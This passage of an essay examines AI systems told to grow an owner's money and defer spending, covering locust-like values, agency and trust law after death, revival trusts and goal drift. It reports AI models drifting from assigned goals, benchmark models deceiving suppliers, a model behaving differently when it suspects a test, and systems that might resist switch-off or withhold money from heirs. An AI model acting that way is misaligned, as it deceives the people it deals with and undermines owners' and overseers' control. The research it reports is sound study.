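Imas is probably right about most people, but Patel's argument requires only a few exceptions. The estate tax returns also suggest that many rich people hold on to their money until illness forces them to part with it, which makes death look more important than contentment in ending accumulation. Patel's argument also requires the accumulators to stay safe from confiscation, heavy taxes and war for decades or centuries, which is harder to defend. Taxes may be less of an obstacle than they seem, since *Taxing Dynasties* (2025) argues that the American estate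 tax has failed to break up family fortunes.

Trammell added that owners may also accumulate to gain political, philosophical or religious influence. If such owners are in an arms race over what society should believe, then until somebody wins they will behave as if they valued growth for its own sake.

### Values that only want growth

Patel's most extreme example was a space probe that copies itself, using each solar system it reaches to send out more probes. In July 2025, Carlsmith used the name "locust-like" for values of this kind, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser, the standard imaginary AI system whose goal is to turn everything into paper clips, instead gathers resources to use them for something, so strategy-stealing can work against it.

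An owner who copies a locust to keep up with it may have nothing left to use. Carlsmith describes a race across space in which burning most of a galaxy's resources makes the journey to the next galaxy 1 percent faster. A locust would burn them. A competitor who wanted to build something with those resources would have to burn them too or fall behind.

A bargain would normally solve this. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer fewer weapons, so each gains from a treaty it can trust. The paperclip maximiser would also rather not burn the galaxy, and would agree to go slower if its rivals did. But a locust does not mind the burning, so it gains little from a rival's promise of restraint. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith says that those who want to use the resources end up in the weaker bargaining position. A locust might still accept a truce if fighting slowed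 its growth, but it would have no reason to accept one that required it to leave resources alone for long.

The interviewer compared a community that wants to garden and enjoy life with an industrial swarm that cares only about growth. The gardeners could follow the deferral plan by competing hard until they had secured some territory and then gardening. Carlsmith answered that this sometimes fails, because the most competitive strategy may waste the land they wanted or require cruelty they reject.

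The woman who likes her growing balance is a much milder case. She still has her resources, so she or her heirs could spend them, whereas a locust has used them up. Carlsmith conceded that locusts are an edge case, chosen because strategy-stealing fails against them. But he also saw a pressure to become more like them, since an agent that starts to value power or growth in itself may gain an advantage over agents that value these only as means. Owners and AI systems could come to value growth partly for its own sake without anyone intending it.

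Carlsmith's remedy is to limit competition, either by preventing such values from arising or by keeping anyone who holds them from becoming too powerful to stop. This could include bans on creating certain kinds of AI system, or limits on space settlement, population growth, technology and weapons. It would be easier to do before any locusts exist, because everyone able to sign an agreement would have a reason to want one. But Carlsmith finds the remedy frightening because it requires a great deal of foresight and control, and people who argue for control tend to imagine their favourite version of it. They might instead get a totalitarian government, or a society that stops learning and experimenting because its authorities suppress newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures probably need substantial limits on locust-like values.

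The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the danger is so large. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and concludes that ignoring locusts entirely would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. Defence might be easier because things in space are far apart and slow to reach, so whoever arrives first could protect a region with a small part of its resources. But the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, in which case defending them would take a lot of resources.

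The 20 percent figure is an average that roughly combines an 80 percent chance of losing almost nothing with a 20 percent chance of losing almost everything, and Greenblatt agrees that the bad case would need serious precautions. The estimate covers only what happens after someone has claimed a region. Greenblatt also warns of a race to launch probes, which would put people who want to think first at a disadvantage and could do comparable damage. Under the deferral plan, AI systems could claim territory while their owners were still thinking, but the owners would have to approve the launches before they knew what they wanted the territory for.

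## What happens to the instruction when the owner dies or loses capacity

An owner who fully intends to spend may die or lose capacity first. Suppose the woman with $1 million dies at seventy, before choosing between medical research and the nature reserve. Her AI system has been growing the money for twenty years, with instructions to keep it until she or her daughter wants it. In law, those instructions lapse and the money passes to her estate. But the system may receive no notice of her death and may go on trading until somebody stops it.

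### How an agent's authority ends

American judges often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law written by judges, lawyers and professors. It describes an agent as someone who acts for a principal, under the principal's control, and has authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. That authority ends when the principal dies, because a dead principal can't control anyone.

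Older courts applied this rule even when nobody involved knew of the death. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, which a New York court decided in 1889, Bridgman had dealt with a man who held a power of attorney from Weber. Weber was already dead. Bridgman had no way of knowing that, but the court held the deal void. The Institute's previous Restatement kept the same general rule, with some exceptions, according to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*

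Under the current version, the agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice of the death, and people who deal with the agent can rely on that authority until they have notice too. Some states have similar statutes. Under the Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, an agent's good-faith acts under a durable power of attorney bind whoever inherits if the agent had no actual knowledge of the death. Michigan has a special rule for members of the armed forces serving abroad, whose agents might not hear of a death for some time.

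An owner's death does not undo actions the agent has already completed. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004) that such actions stand because they require no further use of the agent's authority. By that reasoning, an order the woman's system placed on Monday should survive her death on Tuesday.

Some powers outlast the person who gave them because they protect someone else. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), a borrower had given his lender a power of attorney to sell his shares in two ships. The US Supreme Court held that the power ended when the borrower died, because the lender had permission to sell the shares but no ownership interest in them. The American Law Institute's current rule is more favorable to lenders. Under it, a power survives if it secures a debt that also survives.

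This exception might help the company that supplies the system, but it would not help an owner who wants the system to keep growing the fund. If she had pledged the fund as security for unpaid fees, the company could sell enough of it to pay itself, but would have no right to keep investing the rest.

### Incapacity and the durable power of attorney

News of a death usually arrives within days, but dementia can last for many years. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent can no longer do something that the principal has lost the capacity to do, once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. This made an ordinary power of attorney useless just when a family was likely to need it. Legislatures responded with the durable power of attorney, which lets the agent keep acting after the principal loses capacity but still ends at death.

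Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute, a power of attorney is durable unless the document says otherwise. ClearEstate, a company that helps families settle estates, counts about 32 states that have enacted the act. Under Ohio's statute, *Termination of power of attorney or agents authority*, an agent can use a power no matter how long ago the principal signed it, unless the document sets a time limit.

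The limits on how the agent may use the money matter more for the deferral plan. Under the uniform act, an agent with general authority can invest and manage property, but needs express authority to give it away or put it in a trust. Suppose the woman develops dementia at eighty and dies at ninety-five. Her agent could reinvest everything for those fifteen years, and a fund earning 30 percent a year would grow about fifty-fold. But unless she had expressly authorized large gifts, the agent could not pay for the medical research she had been saving for.

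The restriction exists because relatives sometimes empty old people's accounts, which is a serious danger. But when an owner loses capacity, the restriction can also turn an instruction to defer spending into something very close to an instruction to keep growing the money.

English law has the same effect. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can grant a lasting power of attorney, which must be registered with a public office before it is used. The attorney must act in the person's best interests and can make only limited gifts, such as birthday presents or reasonable donations to charities the person might have supported. Larger gifts need a court's approval. An AI system could not be the attorney, because the attorney must be an adult or, for property, a trust company.

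An English power of attorney also ends at the owner's death. English statutes protect attorneys who did not know of the death and people who dealt with them in good faith, so MemoriTree's *Power of Attorney After Death* overstates the rule when it calls anything done under the power afterwards void.

### Personal agents that keep working

The lawmakers who wrote these rules were thinking of human agents, but millions of people now have software that acts for them. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, works through the apps its user connects and carries on between conversations. The user decides what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. A dot can also take on standing duties, such as watching for an unexpected rise in the internet bill.

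Meta released a competitor, Muse, in the same month. Muse can send emails, book travel and sell a car for its user, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026), which also reports concern inside Meta about how Muse handles sensitive personal data. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) explains that Muse acts once the user has authorised a task, and that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online without approval.

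For now, a dot can't keep shopping for a dead user through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment system, because the user has to approve each purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on amount, category or period. The user's death would then no longer stop the spending. Some financial firms, including Schwab and JPMorgan, block AI agents, which makes it harder for a dot to manage a fortune like the woman's.

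Online companies vary widely in how they deal with a customer's death. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), a report for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, found that most platforms treat death as an edge case. Google lets users decide in advance what happens to an account they stop using, and Apple lets users choose a contact who can access some of their data after they die. These tools help only if the user set them up while alive. Some companies' terms forbid anyone to impersonate a dead customer or even hold the customer's password, although people planning their estates are often told to write their passwords down.

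The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model statute that most states have adopted, gives American executors some help. Directions the user left in the company's settings come first, then the user's will, then the company's terms of service. An executor can also ask the company to close the account, and the company has sixty days to comply. That delay is reasonable for an email account but could be very expensive for a system that trades every minute.

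The company may also first learn of the death from the executor's request. Flanagan and colleagues found no defined protocol for telling online services that a user has died or lost capacity. A government register could supply this information, but some reports of death are mistaken or fraudulent. If companies shut down an agent at the first report, a thief or an angry relative could file a false one to shut down a living owner's agent.

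### Who answers for a trade made after death

A court might not treat the woman's system as an agent at all. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, notes that agency law presumes human agents, and many lawyers doubt that it can apply to AI. The simplest alternative is to treat the system as a tool and its user as the person who makes the trades. This stops working when the user dies, because a dead person cannot make a contract.

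Suppose the owner dies on 1 March, her system buys $2 million of shares on 3 March, and her executor discovers the system on 10 March. If a court borrowed the notice rule from agency law, the 3 March purchase would probably bind her estate, which would take the gain or loss. After 10 March the executor has a duty to take charge of the assets, and could be personally liable for losses if they knowingly let the system keep trading.

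Notice to a machine is harder to define. The system might have read a hospital's email about the owner without anyone at the company that runs it seeing the message. A court could treat the system's information as the company's, or it could decide that only a person can have notice, which would give companies a reason not to check what their systems receive.

Lee calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents because they keep extensive but incomplete influence over agents that are supposed to act for their users. After the user dies, the developer may be the only party able to stop the agent, which makes it an obvious target for a lawsuit. But being able to switch off an agent is different from choosing its investments. *AI Agents and the Law* finds that computer scientists have thought hard about how to make an agent do what its user wants and no more, but have neglected questions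 about loyalty and about outsiders who deal with the agent, which are the questions that remain after the user dies.

*Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*, a page from a campaign for liability rules, imagines a founder who tells an agent to act if she gives no sign of life for seven days. She dies, and the agent locks out her employees, moves company funds and publishes confidential documents. The page proposes that a living person must sign for any such action, and that the system should go into a safe state if nobody does. Someone would then answer for carrying out the instructions, as an executor does under a will. But it isn't obvious what a safe state is for an investment fund, since holding a risky position for six months can be as dangerous as trading it.

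*A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents* proposes a gentler scheme, in which the agent would pause discretionary work when its owner dies but continue critical tasks for a grace period. It would then archive its records, reduce them to a summary or delete itself, as the owner had chosen. For the woman's fund, the passwords would have to be handed over before anything was deleted.

### Trusts, with and without beneficiaries

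An owner who wants her instruction to outlive her needs something other than an agent, usually a trust. She transfers the property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for the beneficiaries on the terms she sets. The trustee's powers do not depend on her continued consent, so they survive her death or dementia. However, many legislatures limit how long a private trust can last. The trustee could use an AI system to invest but would remain responsible for the results.

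A trust or a will would also make sure the daughter gets something. Telling an AI system to keep the money until "she or her daughter" wants it does not make a gift at death, which usually requires a trust or a witnessed will. If the daughter inherits, it will probably be under the ordinary rules for people who die without a will.

Most trusts need a beneficiary because somebody must be able to take a bad trustee to court. For charitable trusts, a state's attorney general can do this. Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, considers trusts that have neither a beneficiary nor an attorney general to enforce them, such as a trust to look after a pet or to keep a dead novelist's letters private. These noncharitable purpose trusts need a private "enforcer", a person the owner names to hold the trustee to the purpose.

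Courts are suspicious of dead-hand control over private property. Simmons gives the example of a man who restores a 1963 Ford Thunderbird and wants to forbid every future owner from adding chrome wheels. A court would probably not enforce the ban, partly because it would make the car harder to sell.

Purpose trusts are also poorly suited to unlimited growth. Under the Uniform Trust Code, another model statute that many states have adopted, a court can decide that a purpose trust holds more than its purpose requires and return the surplus to the owner or the owner's heirs. A judge could estimate how much a 10,000-hectare nature reserve needs, but if the stated purpose were only to make the fund larger, no amount would be a surplus, and a judge might well refuse to accept growth as a purpose.

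### Companies run by software

The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a structure that needs neither a trustee nor an enforcer. It uses the limited liability company, an American type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. In articles from 2014 onwards, Bayern argued that a founder could set up such a company, bind it by agreement to do whatever a computer program decides, and then resign as its only member. The company could still own property and sign contracts, so the program would in practice have many of the legal powers of a person. The founder's death would not affect the company, because the founder would no longer be a member.

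Under many state statutes, a company dissolves after ninety days without members. Bayern argued that founders might be able to override this rule in the company's agreement, or could set up two companies that own each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that this misreads the statutes, whose drafters never meant to let software run a company alone. Scherer's reading seems more likely to persuade a judge, but a founder could try several states and would need only one to accept the arrangement.

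Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible and found them alarming. If a company has no people in it, nobody can be sent to prison, and if one state tried to close it down, it could move to another. LoPucki doubted that governments would prevent this, because they compete for registration fees and ask few questions about who controls the companies.

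The woman could write a spending date into the company's agreement, but after her death the company might have no member, heir or beneficiary with the right to enforce it. If the program kept reinvesting past that date, the profits would stay in the company. An ordinary trust looks much safer for someone worried that the money will never be spent.

### Money for people who expect to come back

Some owners have already asked lawyers to keep their money growing until they are revived after death. Cryonics is the practice of freezing a body or brain soon after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive the person. About 500 people have been frozen so far, and none has been revived, according to Howard's *Frozen Fortunes* (2024). Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, requires a life insurance policy of at least $80,000 for a brain or $200,000 for a whole body. A revival trust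 holds extra money for the patient to use after being revived. Fortune's *5 billionaires who want to live forever* (2013) reports that the casino owner Don Laughlin, aged 81, planned to have his body preserved and his assets frozen.

A trust that holds money for a frozen person's revival is a deferral instruction whose intended beneficiary is legally dead. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes how lawyers write these trusts. Mark House, an Arizona lawyer who has worked with about 100 people planning to be frozen, asks clients to put in at least $500,000 so that trustees' fees do not use up the money. Steve LeBel, a 76-year-old retired hospital executive, plans to put in $100,000, partly to pay for his revival, perhaps 200 years from now. The rest of his money will go to his foundation, his daughter and her husband.

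At a 5 percent return, $100,000 grows to about $1.7 billion in 200 years. If fees and taxes cut the return to 3 percent, it grows to about $37 million. A flat trustee fee of $5,000 a year would take the entire 5 percent return, so the fund would never grow. House's minimum looks sensible because the same fee would take only a fifth of the return on $500,000.

Lawyers disagree about whether a revived cryonics patient is the same person who died. House treats the revived patient as someone new and makes that future person the only beneficiary. A trust protector, who has the power to change the trust's terms, decides whether a revival has happened. Peggy Hoyt, a lawyer in Florida, thinks the revived patient is the same person. She also thinks a trust needs active beneficiaries in the meantime, so her trusts often pay the patient's family or the cryonics organisation. Hoyt makes her clients define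 revival. Some insist on having all their memories, while others would accept a clone or a copy of their brain on a computer.

These trusts may not be enforceable. A frozen patient can't sue, and a person who does not yet exist may not count as a beneficiary. According to Jotwell's review of an article by Simmons, the remedy is to appoint an enforcer, as with other purpose trusts, and to choose the state carefully, since some don't permit one. In early 2024 Howard wrote that no court had tested a revival trust. Howard also found it unclear whether the tax authorities would treat a revived patient as a new taxpayer, which might lead to a large tax on passing wealth to a later generation. George Bearup, an adviser at a trust company, told Bloomberg Government that he would "probably run the other direction" if asked to write one of these trusts.

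Even a valid trust could hold its money forever, because it is very hard to prove that revival will never be possible. Victoria Haneman, a law professor, suggests naming a charity to receive the money if revival proves impossible, but someone would still have to decide when that condition was met. A trustee that decided this would lose its fees, and a cryonics organisation might lose its payments. LeBel wants his cryonics organisation to act as trustee too, which would put the same people in charge of his body and his money.

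Some lawyers advise people who leave money in trust for their own future revival to let a family member end the trust, though a relative who stands to inherit has a financial reason to end it early. Others recommend a fixed termination date. The trust might then end a year before doctors learn how to revive people, but the charity named in it would eventually receive something.

### When the law stops but the program does not

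These rules settle who is entitled to the woman's money, but not who can get at it. Her executor can take a death certificate to her bank, which will usually freeze the account. But her system may also hold the passwords to digital wallets, which often lack estate-planning features, and it may have founded companies in countries where nobody has heard of her. Her executor could be in charge of a fortune without knowing that it exists. An unpaid bill won't shut the system down either, because it pays its running costs from the proceeds.

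Intent alignment gives little guidance here, because the owner whose wishes the system is trying to follow is dead. The system could stop, obey the executor, continue with her last instruction, or work out what she would have wanted. The American Law Institute's rules for human agents offer a close parallel. Under those rules, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. But a system could reasonably conclude that the owner would still agree, particularly if she had told it she distrusted her relatives. Out of loyalty to her, it might then keep the money from the people who now legally own it.

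The owner can make this less likely while she is alive. She could tell the system to hand control to her executor on proof of death, and leave a list of its accounts with her will. She could also tell it to stop making new investments if she has not answered for ninety days. A long illness might then interrupt the fund's growth, but without such a rule the system could treat her silence as another decision to wait.

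## How owners and agents drift from the original purpose

Even if an owner stays alive and well for the whole wait, her money may not serve its original purpose. Suppose that at fifty the woman with $1 million tells her AI system to grow the money, keep it under her control and, when she asks for it back, buy 10,000 hectares of farmland for a nature reserve. Thirty years later, she may have lost interest in wildlife and want a yacht. She may still want the reserve, but after decades of pursuing profit the system might buy the land and keep the best parts for timber. Or neither may have changed, but most food might now come from factories and abandoned farmland might have gone wild, so the reserve would protect nothing that was in danger.

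Value drift is a change over time in what an owner, an heir or an agent is trying to achieve. The yacht and the timber are both examples. The abandoned farmland is a different problem, because everyone's aims stayed the same and only the effect of the instruction changed.

### An owner who expects to change

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

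Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. It is different when a smoker makes a friend promise never to hand over a cigarette, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. Nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgment, but Parfit thinks his wife could still plausibly refuse him if she believes that she made her promise to the young man she married and that this young man no longer exists to release her.

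Her belief fits Parfit's view that psychological connectedness is a large part of what matters in a person's survival. Connectedness consists of the memories, intentions and character traits that link a person at two different dates. These links are strong between today and tomorrow but much weaker over forty years. When they are weak enough, Parfit finds it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as we divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

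The account also affects how long an owner should wait. Ramsey held that later enjoyment should not count for less merely because it is later. Parfit was willing to assume this, but argued that people can rationally care less about their own distant future because they will be less connected to it. A woman of fifty saving for her own comfort at ninety therefore has a reason other than impatience to spend sooner. That reason does not apply to the nature reserve, which she wants for the sake of the wildlife.

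People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for "The End of History Illusion" (2013). Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. People generally expected to change less than people ten years older remembered changing. In a smaller test, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier perform now. Faulty memories may explain some of the gap, and a taste in music is not an ideal. But a deferral plan may run for several decades, which gives people more time to change than the study covered.

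When an owner's younger and older selves disagree, whose wishes should count probably depends on why the owner changed. The Russian knew what he wanted and expected age and wealth to corrupt him. Another owner might wait because she has not yet decided what she wants. Her later self should normally decide, since a change of mind at seventy may be what she was waiting for. But if she was sure about the reserve at fifty and lost interest only because she got used to being rich, her younger self has a stronger claim. Anyone else, including an AI system, would find it hard to tell which had happened.

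Someone else may also have changed the owner's mind. Christiano's essay on strategy-stealing pointed out that if an AI system serves whatever its owner wants, a rival can try to change what the owner wants instead of attacking the system. The owner could protect herself by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions, but few owners would want to live like that.

Any owner could copy the default in the Russian's plan, which gives the land away unless two people agree to stop it. The woman has to act before any of her money is spent, and until then it keeps growing. If she told her system to buy the reserve in year thirty unless she and a friend both objected, gradually losing interest in the reserve would not be enough to stop the purchase. Her system would be a poor substitute for the friend, because it would probably agree to cancel as soon as she asked.

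### Agents told to make money first

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested something close to a deferral instruction on four language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. It first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then sell the polluting companies and return to its real goal. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. Owners make the same change when they come to love a growing balance for its own sake.

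The drift score measured how far each run departed from a comparison run in which the model had only its real goal. If a model put 80 percent of its available money into clean companies in the comparison run and 60 percent after a period of profit-making, its drift score was 0.2. Scores ranged from 0 for no drift to 1 for complete drift. A separate score measured how much of the fund stayed in polluting companies that the model should have sold.

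The models drifted more after longer periods of making money. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, staying close to its goal even after 64 rounds and never putting new money into the wrong companies in 240 runs. Across the models, failing to sell old investments was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones. This is a bad sign for the deferral plan because a system can defer forever just by keeping what it has.

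In another test, the models' original goal was profit, and clients' emails and news stories pressed for lower emissions. The models drifted from this goal too, so they did not simply prefer money. Under a plain instruction, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when lowering emissions was the goal and the pressure favoured profit. The scores fell sharply when the instruction added that the assigned goal was the model's only goal.

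The most likely cause of the drift is that the models copied their own past behaviour. Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making rounds with meaningless repetition of the same length. When they kept the rounds but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

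### When a new model takes over

A thirty-year instruction would outlast many models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the goal was profit and the models received messages urging lower emissions, all except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when some of the same models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, and could see its past actions, they continued its mistakes.

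In one version of the handover, the instruction was to cut emissions for 32 rounds and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini managed the fund through the switch and for ten rounds after it, and a newer model then had ten rounds to realign the fund with the profit goal. Only GPT-5.1 did so consistently. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept old holdings they should have sold.

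Menon and colleagues also changed the instruction halfway through a run, from profit to emissions, without replacing the model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept making profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched too. An AI told for twenty years to grow money could likewise keep growing it after its owner says to spend it.

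These were small simulations, with ten runs of each trading set-up, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. But the results suggest some simple precautions. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably from a predecessor's bad decisions once its instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money tied up in old holdings. The woman could write down which assets the system must sell to pay for the reserve. She could also start each new model with her original instruction and a list of assets, without the record of its predecessor's decisions. The new model would then lose whatever its predecessor had learned about her, which matters if her wishes have changed.

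### Running a business for a year

Other experiments test whether an AI system can stay on task while running a business for a long time. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs of the original version, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents. But every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's working memory was.

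Early real-world trials also went badly. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. In another trial, at a newspaper's offices, the AI started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

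Newer models do better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores models on their bank balance after a simulated year in which suppliers may cheat or fail to deliver. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads, turning $500 into an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 its predecessor Opus 5 earned, so a newer model does not always do better. Andon Labs estimates, as reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, far more than any of these models made.

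The three newest models in that comparison all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. This was not obviously drift, since the benchmark's instructions have told models to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. But few owners who asked for growth would want a model to commit fraud to achieve it.

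Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on the benchmark and suspected throughout that it was being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model remembered reading the paper about the benchmark and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The suspicion may or may not explain the timid trading. But if models do act differently when they suspect a test, an owner cannot fully rely on tests to detect drift.

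Andon Labs has since tried real money again, on 30 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a funeral programme business that made two sales and lost $503. Many good businesses lose money in their first three days, so this trial is little evidence of what would happen over thirty years.

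The vending simulations and the November trial both score models on the money they make, as a growth mandate would. Neither requires the model to spend that money on a purpose at the end, so a model could rank first in both and still never buy the woman's reserve.

### Present wishes and considered wishes

Even a system that never drifts has to decide which of the owner's wishes to follow. Wei Dai and Christiano argued about this in the comments on the strategy-stealing essay. Christiano wanted AI systems to be *corrigible*, which usually means they let people correct them and switch them off. Wei Dai objected that people make many kinds of mistakes, and that a system that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that understands her real goals and plans for them, especially if unaligned rivals exploit the mistakes. Wei Dai compared the owner to someone playing chess against a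 superhuman AI. The player can see the AI taking better positions but can only respond by letting another AI choose every move.

Christiano replied that the system should follow the owner's preferences "on reflection", roughly what she would want if she had thought it through. For example, she may not be able to tell whether she is in control, so a system that keeps her in control cannot rely on her present impression. Wei Dai then pointed out that such a system may resist when she tries to switch it off, if it decides that she would want it to keep running on reflection. Christiano granted that people might, on reflection, want a system that isn't corrigible, and expected a well-calibrated system that reached this conclusion to be right on average. But he added that it may be safer to make systems accept correction in every case.

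The two readings lead to very different results if the woman tells her system to keep growing the money until she asks for it back.

| What happens | The system follows her present wishes | The system follows her considered wishes |
|---|---|---|
| She says "not yet" every year out of habit | It keeps growing the money | It warns her, or buys the reserve without being asked |
| A fraudster persuades her to ask for everything | It hands the money over | It delays or refuses |
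| At eighty she wants the money for a yacht | It hands the money over | It pays only if it thinks she would still want the yacht after reflection |
| She tries to switch the system off | It stops | It may keep running |

If the system follows only the owner's present wishes, her habit of waiting can make it defer spending forever. If it follows her considered wishes, it might end the waiting, but she can no longer be sure of getting the money when she asks. Under her instruction, asking for the money was the only way to end the waiting.

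A sensible compromise is for the system to obey any request from the owner to stop or return the money, perhaps after a week's delay for large sums. If it judges that a request goes against what she would want on reflection, it should warn her but not overrule her. She could still ruin herself, but she would know what she had chosen. If the system wrongly overruled her, she might never find out, because she could mistake its error for a wiser view that she had not reached yet.

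### When the world changes around the instruction

Suppose an English landowner in 1780 had told his steward to protect the family's power by keeping the estate together. Even if the steward had obeyed perfectly, the family would have had much less power a century later, despite still owning the same land. Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people who own all the capital at the start of an AI boom could lose control in a similar way, even if peace and the rule of law survive.

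One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changes over time. Factories and railways earned much higher returns than farmland, and industrialists who had started with little overtook the landowners. In an AI economy, the most valuable capital might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. Owners could try to buy a small piece of everything, but much of the growth is likely to come from new firms that outsiders cannot easily invest in, and even today no fund holds a share of every start-up.

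Owners also fail to capture all the gains from their property. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus as rent. He did not know what the same land was worth to a factory owner, who therefore kept much of the profit and reinvested it. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up capital in the same way. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth and never win any back, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose 50 percent each round, they have less than 1 percent of their original share left after seven. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so the owners lose their share sooner.

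Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do and usually have more say in how it runs. If AI systems manage companies that people cannot understand, shareholders may have little real control despite their legal rights.

Millidge accepts that human fortunes could still grow enormously while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. The woman might then easily afford her reserve, provided that land prices had not risen as fast as the economy. The part of her instruction most at risk is "under my control", because she could own more shares than ever in companies where shareholders' votes no longer decide anything.

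One reader of the forum version, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, questioned the history, noting that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this overlooks the families who lost everything, such as the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A stronger objection was that reliable alignment would remove the conflict between owners and managers, as if the aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with a proportionate share of the industrialists and workers fully devoted to making them richer. This seems a good answer to the problem of disloyal managers, if aligned systems can compete with unaligned ones. Aligned systems would also move the owner's money into new forms of capital, as long as her instruction allowed it.

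But if her system then sells her farmland and buys something she does not understand, she may be unable to tell whether it has adapted or drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift an open challenge.

### Whether good advice would come in time

Davidson argued, in response to concerns about gradual disempowerment, that truthful AI advisers would warn powerful people before they lost control. In a forum debate, another defender of this view argued that shareholders and board members would ask their AI systems how a proposed way of running a company would affect their power, and would vote against it if it would weaken their position. Owners would not need to cooperate, since each would only have to protect their own position. The defender did not object to AI systems making the decisions,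 and thought the important question was who eventually gets to spend the profits.

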